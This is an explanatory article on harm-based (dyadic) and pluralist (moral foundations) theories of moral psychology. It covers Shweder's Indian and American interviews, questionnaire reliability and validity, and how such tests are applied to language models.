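# Harm-based and pluralist moral psychology as ways of measuring the morality of AI

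## Moral psychology and its use on language models

Moral psychology is the study of how people come to judge acts right or wrong. In recent years, researchers have begun to give its questionnaires and story tests to language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out what moral views they express. Every such test is based on some idea of what morality consists of, and psychologists disagree about that. In dyadic morality theory, Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and their colleagues argue that people condemn an act to the extent that they perceive harm in it (roughly, an agent intentionally damaging a vulnerable victim). In moral foundations theory, Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and their colleagues argue that morality grows from several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

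### The son who ate chicken

Most of the disagreement between harm-based and pluralist moral psychology appears in one study from the 1980s. Richard Shweder, a psychological anthropologist at the University of Chicago, and two collaborators wrote 39 very short stories, each about someone breaking a rule of American or Indian life. According to Jonathan Haidt's *The Righteous Mind* (2012), the team interviewed 180 children and 60 adults in the neighbourhood around the university, a matched sample of Brahmins (members of the Hindu priestly caste) in the Indian temple town of Bhubaneswar, and 120 people from low castes, for about 600 long interviews in all.

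Indians and Americans both called it wrong when a man in one story walked up to a sleeping dog and kicked it. In another story, an eldest son has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. The Americans saw nothing wrong with this, but the Indians judged it a serious transgression. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the Indians' answers to follow-up questions indicated that they saw it as a moral matter and not a local custom. The Indians also accepted some acts that Americans saw as plainly harmful or unfair.

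The Brahmins who condemned the son talked about polluting the soul and defiling the body, according to *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, 2022). Taken at face value, that makes the meal a violation of purity, the concern with degradation of body or soul, and the act can be wrong even if nobody suffers. But Shweder had noted in an earlier paper that people in the community also believed such a meal would keep the father's soul from salvation, which would make him the victim of an extremely grave harm.

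The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel and two colleagues defended this second reading in a 1987 reply. They argued that Indians and Americans might agree entirely on what makes an act wrong and differ only about how eating chicken affects the dead. They applied the same reading to another of the stories, about a widow who eats fish. The Indian participants believed fish was a "hot" food that arouses sexual appetite and so could lead the widow into an affair, which would offend her husband's spirit.

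We can't tell from Shweder's interviews which reading is right, because the interviewers never asked whether anyone was harmed. Haidt, who agreed with Shweder, conceded that this control was missing. Both sides accept that the Brahmins morally condemned the son, but they disagree about what the condemnation depends on. Suppose a Brahmin stopped believing that the meal could hurt the father's soul. Gray's theory predicts that the condemnation would weaken unless the Brahmin thought of another victim, while Haidt's allows it to remain just as strong, because defilement can be reason enough to condemn the son.

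### From Kohlberg to Gray

The debate is about sixty years old. Its participants wrote much of its history, so their accounts of each other warrant some caution.

In the 1960s, Lawrence Kohlberg gave children moral dilemmas. In the best known, a man called Heinz has a dying wife and can get the medicine she needs only by stealing it. Kohlberg scored the children mainly on their reasons for saying that Heinz should or shouldn't steal it. He sorted these reasons into six stages, from fear of punishment through respect for rules to abstract principles of justice. The highest stages did not include rules about food, ritual and the body, which psychologists of the period mostly set aside as religion or custom.

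Turiel, a student of Kohlberg's, found an easier test. An interviewer tells a child about a boy who comes to school without the required uniform and asks whether that was all right. The interviewer then asks whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it, or in another school with no such rule. Children usually say yes to both, but they say no to both when the story is about a girl who pushes a boy off a swing. Most children make this distinction by age four, often earlier, which contradicted Kohlberg's view that young children treat all rules alike. Turiel classed the rules that children treat as universal and unalterable as moral, and the rest as conventions. He held that moral rules concern harm, justice and rights.

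This is why the Bhubaneswar interviews posed a problem. Shweder used probes much like Turiel's, and the answers classed the son's meal as a moral violation, though the story had no obvious victim. But Shweder also asked whether someone should stop or punish the offender. Turiel's school rejects that as a sign of moral judgment because people also punish breaches of convention. So part of the gap between the results in India and Chicago could come from the questions.

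Shweder drew three "ethics" from this work. The ethic of autonomy concerns the rights and welfare of individuals, the ethic of community concerns duties within a group, and the ethic of divinity concerns sacred order, sin and pollution. One person can use all three to object to the same act. For example, an opponent of gay marriage might say that it hurts children, destroys the fabric of society and violates God's will. Gray and colleagues point out that these ethics are themes in how people argue, and that the scheme does not require a separate mental mechanism behind each.

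Haidt added the control that Shweder had left out. He wrote stories about offensive acts done in private with no apparent victim, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it, and asked people directly whether anyone was hurt. With Brazilian collaborators, he ran 360 interviews in Philadelphia, Porto Alegre and Recife. Participants in Recife treated the acts as moral wrongs more often than those in Philadelphia, but social class mattered much more than city, and poorer groups moralized more in all three cities. Haidt then made a stronger claim than Shweder's. In moral foundations theory, which he first developed with Craig Joseph, the themes are innately prepared parts of the mind, each with its own evolutionary origin. Purity, for instance, is supposed to have begun as an aversion to spoiled food and diseased corpses and then spread to sex, the sacred and the natural order.

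Gray's work returns to harm, but treats it as something people perceive. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) proposed dyadic morality to unify the domains that others had separated. A later handbook chapter, *The Moral Domain* (2025), presents this position as a combination of the two older ones. It keeps Turiel's idea that harm drives moral judgment and Haidt's idea that judgment is intuitive and varies with culture. On this view, cultures differ in where people see harm. The son's meal is then a harm case because Brahmins saw the father as harmed, whether or not a visitor from Chicago would have.

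Researchers still disagree about whether communities have fundamentally distinct moralities or whether all moralities rest on the same basic concerns. *Moral Development*, an encyclopedia entry by Dahl and Srinivasan published in July 2026, lists this among the field's big open questions.

### Describing and prescribing

Both theories are descriptive, meaning that they are about how people judge, whereas a normative claim is about what is in fact right or wrong. For example, one can establish that Brahmins in Bhubaneswar treat the son's meal as a moral transgression without taking any view on whether the son did wrong. The philosopher William Frankena drew the same distinction by noting that "moral" has two opposites, "immoral" and "non-moral". The second applies when someone asks whether a judgment is a moral one or a matter of etiquette, law or taste.

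Psychologists have not always limited themselves to describing moral judgments without evaluating them. Kohlberg ranked his stages of moral development, with impartial justice at the top, and Haidt objects that defining morality as justice in advance was bound to favour secular and egalitarian outlooks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of Turiel's followers and some of his critics make a different mistake. They show that people hold a judgment as a moral one, then write as though they had shown it to be true.

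This mistake is easy to make with AI, because people who test a model's morality usually want to know whether the model is good. A finding that a model gives purity very little weight is descriptive, and shows that the model differs from many people. Whether this is a defect depends on what one thinks a model ought to value, which neither Gray's theory nor Haidt's can determine. A developer could sensibly want a model that accurately predicts the Brahmins' verdict on the son but does not itself condemn him.

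The dispute is also partly about words. Philosophers spent decades trying to define "moral judgment" without coming close to a consensus. Dahl and Srinivasan observe that most theorists agree that people make judgments out of concern for authority, loyalty and purity, but differ over whether to call those concerns moral. The choice of label alone would hardly matter for testing. The dispute is also about whether perceived harm is what moves people to condemn, a causal question that does not depend on how "moral" is defined.

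### What a score on a test means

Evidence on that question comes mostly from questionnaires, and the arguments about them involve a few technical terms. A made-up example with no moral content is enough to explain the terms.

Suppose a psychologist wants to measure frugality. She writes six statements and asks people to rate from 0 to 5 how well each describes them. Three are about money ("I compare prices," "I save every month," "I seldom buy on impulse") and three are about waste ("I mend my clothes," "I eat leftovers," "I turn off lights"). The six statements form a *scale*, and a person's score is the average of their six ratings.

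*Reliability* is the consistency of the scores. One form of it is stability, meaning that the same person gets about the same score next month. Another is internal consistency, meaning that people who rate themselves high on one statement tend to do so on the others. The usual index of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardized form, for k items whose average correlation with one another is r,

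α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With six items and an average correlation of 0.3, alpha is 1.8 / 2.5 = 0.72, which many researchers would accept.

*Factor analysis* looks for a small number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that would reproduce the full table of correlations between items. Suppose the money items correlate with each other at 0.6, as do the waste items, but any money item correlates with any waste item at only 0.1. The table then has two factors, but the average over all fifteen pairs is still 0.3 and alpha is still 0.72, so a respectable alpha does not show that a scale measures one thing. On this scale, someone who is careful with money but wasteful at home gets the same middling score as someone with the opposite habits.

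It also does not establish *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what its name promises. If the frugality score is valid, it should agree with other signs of frugality, such as bank records (convergent validity). It should also be distinct from measures of other things, such as poverty (divergent or discriminant validity). People who mend their clothes because they cannot afford new ones would score high without being frugal by temperament. Gray and colleagues argue that measures of purity lack both kinds of validity and pick up religion, politics and the weirdness of the acts described.

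The last term is *measurement invariance*, which concerns comparisons between groups. A simple model of one answer is

answer = baseline + loading × trait + noise

where the loading is how strongly the item tracks the trait. A scale is invariant across two groups when each item has the same baseline and the same loading in both. Imagine giving the frugality scale in a town where the lights switch themselves off. Nobody there turns off lights, the baseline of that item drops, and the whole town looks less frugal than it is. Comparing average scores requires equal baselines as well as equal loadings. The same requirement applies when one of the "groups" is a language model, and there is no reason to take it for granted that a statement works on a model as it works on a person.

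### Three routes to a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable values, often many billions. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the values until these probabilities fit an enormous body of writing, most of it by people. To produce text, a program picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the function again. After this initial training, developers train the network further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it replies to questions as an assistant would. Its replies to a moral question therefore depend partly on how people write about right and wrong and partly on what the developer and the raters approved of.

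The most direct way to apply moral psychology to a language model is to ask it questions. A researcher enters a questionnaire item with its rating scale, records the number the model gives, and computes a score as for a human respondent. Researchers have done this with tests from most of the history above. MINT Lab's digest of this work, *Language Model Moral Competence*, includes a 2024 study in which researchers gave models the Defining Issues Test, derived from Kohlberg's dilemmas, in six languages. GPT-4 scored about as well as graduate students when tested in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Two weaker models did no better than chance in Hindi.

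How well models do on moral tests depends heavily on how the questions are presented. MINT Lab also describes a 2025 pair of experiments by Kilov and colleagues, in which models generally outdid non-expert humans on ready-made ethical vignettes, but several did significantly worse than humans on new scenarios that mixed morally relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Those models are now well behind the best, but the design problem applies to newer models too. Whoever writes a tidy vignette has already picked out what matters morally, as has whoever writes a questionnaire item that mentions purity or harm by name.

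Psychological theories also influence AI through labels on text. People tag sentences or social media posts with categories drawn from a theory, and developers use the tags to train software that sorts new text, or to grade what a model writes. For example, a sentence might say that a son ate chicken the day after his father died. An annotator using Haidt's list would probably tag it as purity, perhaps with authority or loyalty added. With a scheme built on Gray's theory, the annotator would have to say who caused the harm, who suffered it and how severe it was, and the answer would depend on whether the annotator had heard of the belief that the meal harms the father's soul. Software trained on either set of tags will reproduce the scheme, including any flaws.

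The remaining method examines a network's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token as it processes text. Researchers can feed in many passages that involve purity and many that do not, and search for a direction in the space of activations that separates the two sets. They can then strengthen or suppress that direction and see whether the model's answers change. Success would show that the network represents purity in some form, but it would not necessarily support the claim that purity is a foundation of human morality. Gray and colleagues accept that purity is a real theme in moral rhetoric, and a network trained on human writing could learn it from that rhetoric alone.

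## Harm as dyadic morality theory defines it

Whether the son who ate chicken harmed anyone depends on the definition of "harm", and Kurt Gray and his colleagues use an unusual one. In dyadic morality theory, an act is harmful to the extent that an observer sees an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient. A moral patient is any being that the observer takes to be capable of suffering or damage, and "dyadic" refers to the pair of agent and patient. This definition is narrower than everyday usage in requiring an intentional agent, which rules out harm by a falling tree, but much wider in what it accepts as a patient, which can include a soul.

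### Agent, patient and causal link

The two roles come from research on how people perceive minds. *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) describes a large survey in which people rated the mental capacities of adults, babies, animals, God and other beings. The ratings varied along two independent dimensions. One was agency, the capacity to intend and act, which includes self-control and judgment. The other was experience, the capacity to feel such things as hunger, fear and pain. Respondents rated adult humans high in both, children and animals high in experience but low in agency, God high in agency but low in experience, and the dead low in both.

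Respondents also said how much each being deserved moral rights and how morally responsible it was. Rights correlated with perceived experience, and responsibility with perceived agency. A puppy, for example, deserves protection but can't deserve blame.

Harm in Gray's sense therefore needs a mind that acts (the agent), a mind that feels (the patient) and a causal link between them, and all three come in degrees. People strongly condemn a chief executive who hits a two-year-old, but hardly anyone condemns a one-year-old who squashes an ant. The causal link can also vary while the agent and patient stay the same. Poisoning an allergic opponent by recommending a salad with peanuts seems worse than keeping quiet while the opponent orders it. People are also more forgiving of a drug company that raises the price of a life-saving medicine through an intermediary than of one that raises it directly.

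Each part is also a matter of perception. Nobody can observe another being's pain directly, and people's estimates of it shift with their interests. Gray and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants who had eaten beef jerky later attributed less of a mind to cows than those who had eaten cashews. Perceptions also depend on beliefs about the world. The survey's respondents rated the dead low on experience, so they would presumably have struggled to see a dead father as a victim in the way the Brahmins did.

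Finally, the theory holds that people perceive harm intuitively, much as they see that a face is angry, rather than by adding up consequences. Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five is reacting to a perceived harm, even though the refusal leads to more deaths. So a person can be very sensitive to harm in this sense without being a utilitarian.

### Injury, badness and harm by stipulation

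Falls, earthquakes and most car accidents injure people without anyone intending it, and nobody calls an earthquake immoral. But people condemn drunk driving even when the driver gets home without injuring anyone. Critics raised recklessness and negligence as counterexamples to the theory. Gray's group replied that people imagine the crash that could have happened. This accounts for the missing injury better than for the missing intention, since the driver never meant to hurt anyone. The theory can still respond that immorality is a matter of degree. People blame parents whose baby dies after they forget it in a hot car, but less than they blame parents who beat a baby to death.

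This emphasis on intention separates the theory from simpler harm-based monism. Monist views hold that all wrongdoing shares a single property, and an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) identifies that property as causing pain or suffering. Taken literally, that would make an accidental shove as wrong as a deliberate one that hurts just as much.

Perceived harm is also narrower than badness. A wasted afternoon is bad but may have no culprit or victim. In some studies, Gray's group therefore had participants rate how unpleasant, weird or disgusting acts were, and checked whether perceived harm still predicted condemnation after controlling for those ratings.

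For Gray, whether an act is harmful depends on what participants perceive, even if the researcher stipulates that it is harmless. A researcher may intend secret, consensual incest between siblings in a story to be harmless, for example, but many participants see a victim.

### Norms, feelings and harm

In the 2018 version of the theory, condemnation has three ingredients: a norm violation, negative affect (an unpleasant feeling) and perceived harm. "All morality is harm" is therefore an incomplete summary. Giving a stranger a million dollars breaks with what people expect, but nobody condemns it because it doesn't feel bad. A restaurant customer who spits into her own soup before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts the other customers. They might say that it is "wrong", but few would treat it as immoral in the way that theft is because, on this theory, they don't perceive harm.

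The same contrast can occur within a single norm, such as punctuality. Being late for a job interview is foolish, but being late for a daughter's wedding can be a moral failing because it hurts her.

According to the theory, harm makes a disagreeable breach of a norm immoral, while norms and feelings help determine how strongly people condemn it. This is a claim about what usually happens. In the 2018 version, wrongs that people see as harmless are logically possible but should be rare, unstable and hard to maintain without deliberate reasoning.

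The three ingredients are difficult to separate in practice. A murder harms someone, but it also breaks a norm and upsets people, and people who already feel bad are more likely to see harm. An experiment that adds harm to a story will therefore tend to add a norm violation and bad feelings too, so it is hard to attribute the whole effect to harm.

Gray and colleagues had earlier made a stronger claim, calling mind perception the "essence" of moral judgment and holding that people understand all moral transgressions as intention plus suffering. Several commentators objected that the evidence did not support so broad a claim, and Gray's group conceded the point in 2018. By then they had also changed the definition from a patient who suffers to a vulnerable patient who undergoes damage. The later wording makes it easier to count a soul or a nation as a victim, so it is harder to find a condemned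 act that has no victim.

The most recent statements of the theory are strong again. In his book *Outraged*, as quoted by Deseret News (2025), Gray calls feelings of harm "the master key of morality" and applies this to "all people". The current academic statement, Gray and Pratt's (2025) review *Morality in our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, contains the sentence "harmless wrongs do not exist", according to the blog Exploring the Problem Space. One well-established harmless wrong would refute that sentence, but not the 2018 claim that such wrongs are rare.

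### From harm to wrongness and back

According to an article in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, the theory treats moral judgment as a kind of categorization. People recognize a bird by comparing it with a template, a rough mental composite of typical birds. A robin matches better than an ostrich, so people classify it faster and more confidently. In *dyadic comparison*, people compare an act with a template of an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable patient, noting who acted, on whom and with what effect. The closer the match, the more immoral the act seems. As with birds, some cases are clear and others doubtful, and no sharp boundary separates immoral acts from acceptable ones.

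The template also influences what people perceive once they have begun to condemn. This is *dyadic completion*, the tendency to fill in whichever part of the dyad is absent or unclear:

- **A causal link.** The psychologist Mark Alicke found that people held a driver more responsible for a crash if he was rushing home to hide cocaine than if he had an innocent reason to hurry.
- **An agent.** After accidents and natural disasters, people look for someone to blame, such as a company or God.
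- **A patient.** Gray and colleagues report that participants who had read about someone rubbing faeces on a Bible then rated a child as expressing more suffering.

Comparison leads from perceived harm to a judgment of wrongness, and completion leads from that judgment to more perceived harm, so each can strengthen the other. Schein and Gray (2016), in *Moralization and Harmification*, call this the dyadic loop and illustrate it with a sheltered person who sees a pornographic magazine for the first time. If she has even a slight intuition of harm, the magazine seems somewhat immoral. She then automatically looks for more harm, finds some and condemns the magazine more strongly. Eventually she believes that pornography turns men into sexual predators. If she has no intuition of harm at first, the loop doesn't start and pornography remains a matter of taste to her. A small difference between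 two people's first intuitions can therefore grow into a large moral disagreement.

Schein and Gray give no strengths for the two links, although the outcome depends on them. Suppose, for illustration, that each point of perceived harm adds *a* points of wrongness, and each point of wrongness adds *b* points of harm. An act that starts with *h* points of harm ends with

h + h·ab + h·(ab)² + … = h / (1 − ab)

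as long as *ab* is less than 1. If both links have a strength of 0.5, then *ab* is 0.25 and perceived harm rises by only a third before it settles. If *ab* is 1 or more, it keeps rising until something outside the loop stops it. The pornography story needs links near or above that threshold. But many people disapprove mildly of gossip for decades without ever coming to see it as an outrage, so for many acts the links must be weaker.

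The loop can also weaken. Schein and Gray argue that people often stop condemning something because they come to see more harm in opposing it. Campaigners for same-sex marriage, for instance, drew attention to the suffering of gay people who could not marry. People can also stop condemning something because they abandon a whole worldview. Those who stop believing in God and the soul no longer see masturbation as damaging the soul or provoking divine anger.

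The remaining process is *moral typecasting*. People see most adults as both agents and patients, but in a moral situation they tend to cast someone as one or the other. The more responsible a person seems, the less they seem to suffer, and someone who seems to suffer more also seems less responsible. This would explain why heroes seem better able to withstand pain, and why a harshly punished offender seems less responsible. Gray's group explains some victim blaming the same way, arguing that observers who think a woman brought a sexual assault on herself see her as an agent and so see less of her suffering.

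Typecasting makes acts that people do to themselves difficult for the theory to explain. Many supposed violations of purity are of this kind, such as eating a forbidden food alone. If people seldom see one being as both agent and patient, they need to find another victim. Under the theory, that victim can be the person's soul or future self, or society.

### Evidence that harm causes condemnation

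If condemnation makes people see harm, ratings of harm and wrongness will be correlated whichever comes first. The correlation therefore can't show that harm causes condemnation. To test that, an experimenter has to change the harm and see whether the condemnation changes.

People already have opinions about ordinary acts, so Hester, Payne and Gray used invented verbs in *Promiscuous condemnation* (2020), in sentences such as "John gished Mary". They collected 76 of these verbs from earlier research on language and combined them at random with common first names. American participants recruited online had a few seconds to classify each sentence as "Immoral" or "Not Immoral". Since the verbs mean nothing, any difference in their answers had to come from the rest of the sentence.

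| What varied | Example | Judged immoral |
|---|---|---|
| Target (54 participants) | "John pelled" | 24% |
| | "John pelled Mary" | 52% |
| Intention (81 participants) | "accidentally pelled" | 12% |
| | "pelled" | 42% |
| | "intentionally pelled" | 60% |
| Suffering (64 participants) | "…Mary, who laughed" | 17% |
| | "…Mary" | 39% |
| | "…Mary, who cried" | 68% |

The percentages for intention average over sentences with and without a target, and those for suffering average over deliberate, accidental and unspecified acts.

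Intention and suffering also strengthened each other's effect on condemnation. The gap in condemnation between deliberate and accidental acts was about 35 percentage points larger when the target cried than when the target laughed. That fits the idea that people judge the combination of agent, patient and damage rather than adding up separate faults. But few participants condemned any act that made the target laugh, so intention could make little difference in those cases.

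These effects are causal, because the experimenters controlled the wording and assigned verbs and names at random. They also reflect more than general negativity. In a further experiment with 120 people, participants called accidents "negative" 41% of the time but "immoral" only 19%. But each participant saw every version of the sentences and could have guessed what the experimenters were looking for. Hester and colleagues addressed this by asking other participants to interpret the sentences and rate the actor's character, without mentioning morality. Participants again viewed actors with a target more negatively than actors alone.

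The experiments show that signs of harm are enough to make people condemn an act they know almost nothing else about. Haidt accepts this too, since care is one of his foundations. But the experiments do not show that harm is necessary for condemnation. None of the sentences mentioned a flag, a corpse or a disobeyed parent, so the experiments could not have detected a separate response to disloyalty, impurity or disrespect.

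Other causal evidence concerns how people perceive minds. Gray and colleagues describe an experiment that used magnetic pulses to disrupt a brain region involved in understanding other people's thoughts. Participants then gave less weight to an agent's intentions and more to the outcome. This supports the agent's place in the theory, though most rival theories also give intention a role.

Studies of children provide evidence for both directions of the loop. Rottman and colleagues told seven-year-olds about unfamiliar acts, such as people covering their heads with sticks. Children who heard that the acts were harmful judged them immoral, and still did so three months later. This is good evidence that belief in harm can create a new moral judgment. But children who heard only that such acts were "just wrong" also came to associate them with harm. Their judgments began with an adult's word,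 so moral judgments don't always begin with perceived harm. Gray's group accepts this, and predicts that such judgments last only if they become tied to harm.

Gray's group also asked 100 people online to write down the first morally wrong act that came to mind. More than 90% named an act the researchers classed as harmful, such as murder, stealing, adultery or abuse, and this was true of both liberals and conservatives. The result shows that harm is typical of wrongdoing, but it is weak evidence that harm is what causes people to judge an act wrong. People could also see some harmless acts as wrong but think of them less readily, just as people asked to name a mammal say "dog" far more often than "platypus". The classification matters too, because a supporter of moral foundations theory could count adultery as a breach of loyalty or purity.

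Gray's group had participants classify 60 acts as quickly as they could by whether they were immoral, harmful or unpleasant. Participants took about 600 milliseconds to judge murder and rape harmful, about 700 for adultery and abuse, about 800 for prostitution and lying, and about 850 for disrespect and gossip. Judgments of immorality followed a similar order. The more harmful an act was, the faster participants classified it as immoral, even after the researchers controlled for how negative the acts were in general. Participants answered the question about harm at least as fast as the question about immorality.

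These response times are evidence against one rival explanation, that people condemn an act first and then slowly reason their way to a harm that would justify the condemnation. They don't show that perceiving harm causes the condemnation. People can answer one question quickly without using that answer to reach another, and almost any question about wrongdoing is easy to answer for murder. People may also judge murder quickly because they have so often heard it called both harmful and wrong.

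### One template and many moralities

The same template can support very different moral codes because people can fill each part of it differently. Medieval European courts tried pigs, which makes sense only if a pig can be a responsible agent. People who believe in witchcraft think that chanting can cause injury. The Hua of New Guinea believe that the blood of a community's members is intertwined, so that someone who defiles his own body endangers everyone else. The current version of the theory keeps this structure. Gray and Pratt write in their review that people construct harm from universal elements, including intention, causation and suffering, but that what counts as harm depends on culture.

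Under the theory, people can therefore value loyalty, authority and purity without treating them as moral values. A liberal professor may think that graduate students should respect their supervisors without thinking that a disrespectful student is immoral. Most people would agree that teenage sex violates the value of chastity, but they disagree about whether chastity is a moral matter. Gray's group predicts that people moralize a value to the extent that they think violating it harms someone. So disloyalty should seem especially wrong in a society that faces destruction in war, where a single defector can get others killed.

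Haidt's theory has a small number of foundations, but Gray's has no fixed number of moral values, because any norm can become moral once people connect it with a victim. People who differ over who can be a victim should therefore disagree morally. In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, Womick, Kubin and colleagues tested this in twelve studies of political disagreement. They grouped possible victims into four clusters: the environment, the "othered", the powerful and the divine. Participants' beliefs about how vulnerable these victims were predicted their moral judgments, and usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgment better than the moral foundations did.

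This flexibility creates a problem when someone says that purity itself is the victim. One of Shweder's Indian participants said that a widow who eats "hot" food will lose her sanctity. Gray's group treats sanctity as an "intermediary", a value that people picture as vulnerable in its own right. But if damage to sanctity were enough to count as harm, every violation of purity would be harmful by definition, and no experiment could distinguish Gray's theory from Haidt's. To avoid this, the theory must count lost sanctity as harm only when it leads to more concrete damage, such as the suffering that Shweder's participant expected for the widow. Gray's group said in 2018 that this part of the theory would be easy to test but that nobody had yet done so. Researchers would have to ask who gets hurt and how, because a person who rates the widow's meal as "harmful" might mean only that it is impure.

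## What a moral foundation is and how questionnaires measure it

In moral foundations theory, Haidt and his colleagues call innately prepared moral concerns *foundations*. One foundation is purity, so under the theory a widow who eats "hot" food can do wrong by defiling herself, even if nobody suffers. Haidt describes *Intuitive ethics*, a 2004 essay he wrote with Craig Joseph, as his first statement of the theory. Researchers usually cite a later account, *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013).

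### Four claims about the moral mind

Graham and colleagues reduce the theory to four claims and write that psychologists would have to abandon it if any one proved false.

Graham and colleagues use *nativism* for the claim that some of morality is innate, meaning "organized in advance of experience". They compare the mind to a book, with genes writing the first draft and experience revising it. They draw an analogy to an experiment in which young rhesus monkeys with no fear of snakes watched a video of an adult monkey reacting fearfully to a plastic snake. After a single viewing, they feared it too. Other young monkeys who saw an adult react the same way to plastic flowers learned no fear. Graham and colleagues suspect that children learn vengefulness about as easily as monkeys learn to fear snakes, while years of Sunday lessons may not teach them to love their enemies. They offer this only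 as an analogy, without an experiment that compares the two lessons.

*Cultural learning* revises the draft. A girl in a traditional Hindu household bows to elders, guests and gods, and as an adult she bows automatically when she meets a respected politician. A girl in a secular American household gets no such practice and may grow up with little feeling for rank. On this theory, both girls began with the same draft. The word "foundation" expresses the same idea, since builders can put up very different houses on identical stone platforms and leave some platforms unused.

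*Intuitionism* is the claim that moral judgments usually appear as sudden feelings of approval or disapproval, without any awareness of weighing evidence. On this view, people mostly reason afterwards, when they have to defend the judgment to others.

Finally, *pluralism* is the claim that our ancestors faced several recurring social problems and evolved a different response to each. Graham and colleagues say that there is more than one foundation, but that they don't know how many.

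Gray shares Haidt's emphasis on intuition and culture but rejects pluralism. Graham and colleagues grant that harm might be the most typical moral concern. But they object to reducing every moral judgment to it, because they think this stretches "harm" to cover anything people consider morally bad.

### Modules in a weak sense

Haidt and Joseph sometimes describe foundations in terms of mental *modules*. For the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a module is a mechanism that works in isolation from the rest of the mind and has a fixed place in the brain. Optical illusions illustrate this isolation, because one line can still look longer than another after you have measured both and found them equal.

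Haidt and Joseph use "module" in a weaker sense, for a mechanism that specializes in one kind of problem, such as detecting cheats, but can work with other modules and change with experience. They also borrow the anthropologist Dan Sperber's idea of a "learning module", an innate template that generates more specific modules during childhood. The Hindu girl's automatic bow would be one of these acquired modules. A foundation is a set of related modules, but Graham and colleagues add that people can accept the theory without accepting modules, as long as they believe in the innate first draft.

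This weak sense makes the theory easier to defend but harder to test. Graham and colleagues don't expect five distinct patterns of bodily or brain activity, so failing to find a "purity area" in brain scans does not count against the theory. The evidence has to come instead from how children develop, how other species behave and how people's judgments group together.

### The foundations

Sperber also distinguishes between what a module evolved to detect and what sets it off today. Haidt calls these the module's original and current triggers. For **care**, the original trigger was distress in one's own child. Current triggers include baby seals, cartoon characters and suffering strangers in the news. For **fairness**, the original triggers were cheating and cooperation by one's partners in an exchange. Today people can also feel cheated by a vending machine that takes their dollar and delivers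 nothing.

The care foundation is much narrower than Gray's idea of perceived harm. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) defines it as intuitions about avoiding "emotional and physical damage to another individual". This definition does not cover harm to a nation, and it may not cover harm to the soul of a dead father. A person with a low care score may therefore still see a lot of harm in the world.

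**Loyalty** is about cooperating with one's own group and competing with others. Chimpanzees also compete in coalitions, but Graham and colleagues argue that language, weapons and tribal markers made such conflict far more decisive for humans. They cite the Robbers Cave study of the 1950s, in which researchers divided boys at a summer camp into two groups. Contests made the groups hostile, and tasks that required everyone's help reduced the hostility. Current triggers include sports teams, brands and nations, and the typical emotions are group pride and rage at traitors. If a footballer publicly celebrates a rival club's victory, his teammates may be furious even though he hasn't obviously injured anyone. Haidt can explain their anger as a response to betrayal, whereas Gray has to suppose that they see the team, or someone in it, as a victim.

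**Authority** is about relationships within a hierarchy. It underlies obedience, deference and the legitimacy people grant to courts, police and bosses. It also creates duties for superiors. For example, Atari and colleagues list a draft item for the newer questionnaire saying that authorities should care for those beneath them. American social conservatives tend to see obedience as a virtue, while social liberals may be indifferent to it or see it as a vice.

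Most hunter-gatherer societies are egalitarian, which is a problem for the idea that respect for authority is innate. Graham and colleagues reply, following the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, that hunter-gatherers have hierarchical tendencies but work to suppress them, and that hierarchies appear quickly once a group takes up farming. This is plausible, since most other primates have hierarchies. But one could defend almost any proposed foundation in the same way, by saying that societies that seem to lack it are suppressing it.

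Gray could also use the definition of authority to argue that concern about authority is concern about harm. According to Atari and colleagues, people see deference and tradition as "providing stability and fending off chaos", and someone who condemns disobedience because it leads to chaos is worried about harm.

**Purity** supposedly dates from when our ancestors came down from the trees, lived in larger and denser groups, and ate more meat, some of it scavenged. These changes exposed them to more germs and parasites, and disgust helped protect them. The foundation's original triggers were waste and diseased people. Graham and colleagues list immigration and "deviant sexuality" among its current triggers, and chastity, piety, temperance and cleanliness among its virtues.

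Original and current triggers differ more for purity than for any other foundation. The label covers both a traveller's disgust at the thought of using a stranger's toothbrush and a Brahmin's belief that a meal can pollute the soul. Other researchers have proposed dividing the foundation, for example into food purity and sexual purity. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, found that answers to the purity items split into two groups.

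### What qualifies as a foundation

Critics called the original list arbitrary, because Haidt and Joseph had drawn it from their reading of five books and articles. In 2013, Graham and colleagues responded with five criteria, modelled on the psychologist Paul Ekman's criteria for basic emotions:

1. People commonly condemn violations by others, even when the violations don't affect them. Gossip is a good place to look.
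2. Violations cause fast, automatic emotional reactions. A photo or a one-sentence story should be enough.
3. The concern is widespread across cultures, though it need not be universal. Hunter-gatherer societies carry extra weight because they may resemble the conditions in which the foundations evolved.
4. There is evidence of innate preparation, such as similar behaviour in other primates or in children too young to have been taught it.
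5. An existing evolutionary theory explains how the concern helped individuals to survive and reproduce.

A new candidate must also be distinct from the foundations already on the list.

Graham and colleagues think that fairness meets all five criteria extremely well. People gossip about cheats everywhere, nobody has found a society that does not care about reciprocity, and the biologist Robert Trivers had already explained why returning favours and punishing cheats pays off. But even fairness has a gap on the fourth criterion, where the evidence in 2013 was uneven:

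| Foundation | Problem it is meant to solve | Infants | Other primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting one's children | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness | Gaining from partnerships | Yes | Disputed |
| Loyalty | Forming coalitions | Yes | Yes |
| Authority | Getting on within a hierarchy | Not yet shown | Yes |
| Purity | Avoiding disease | Not yet shown | Not yet shown |

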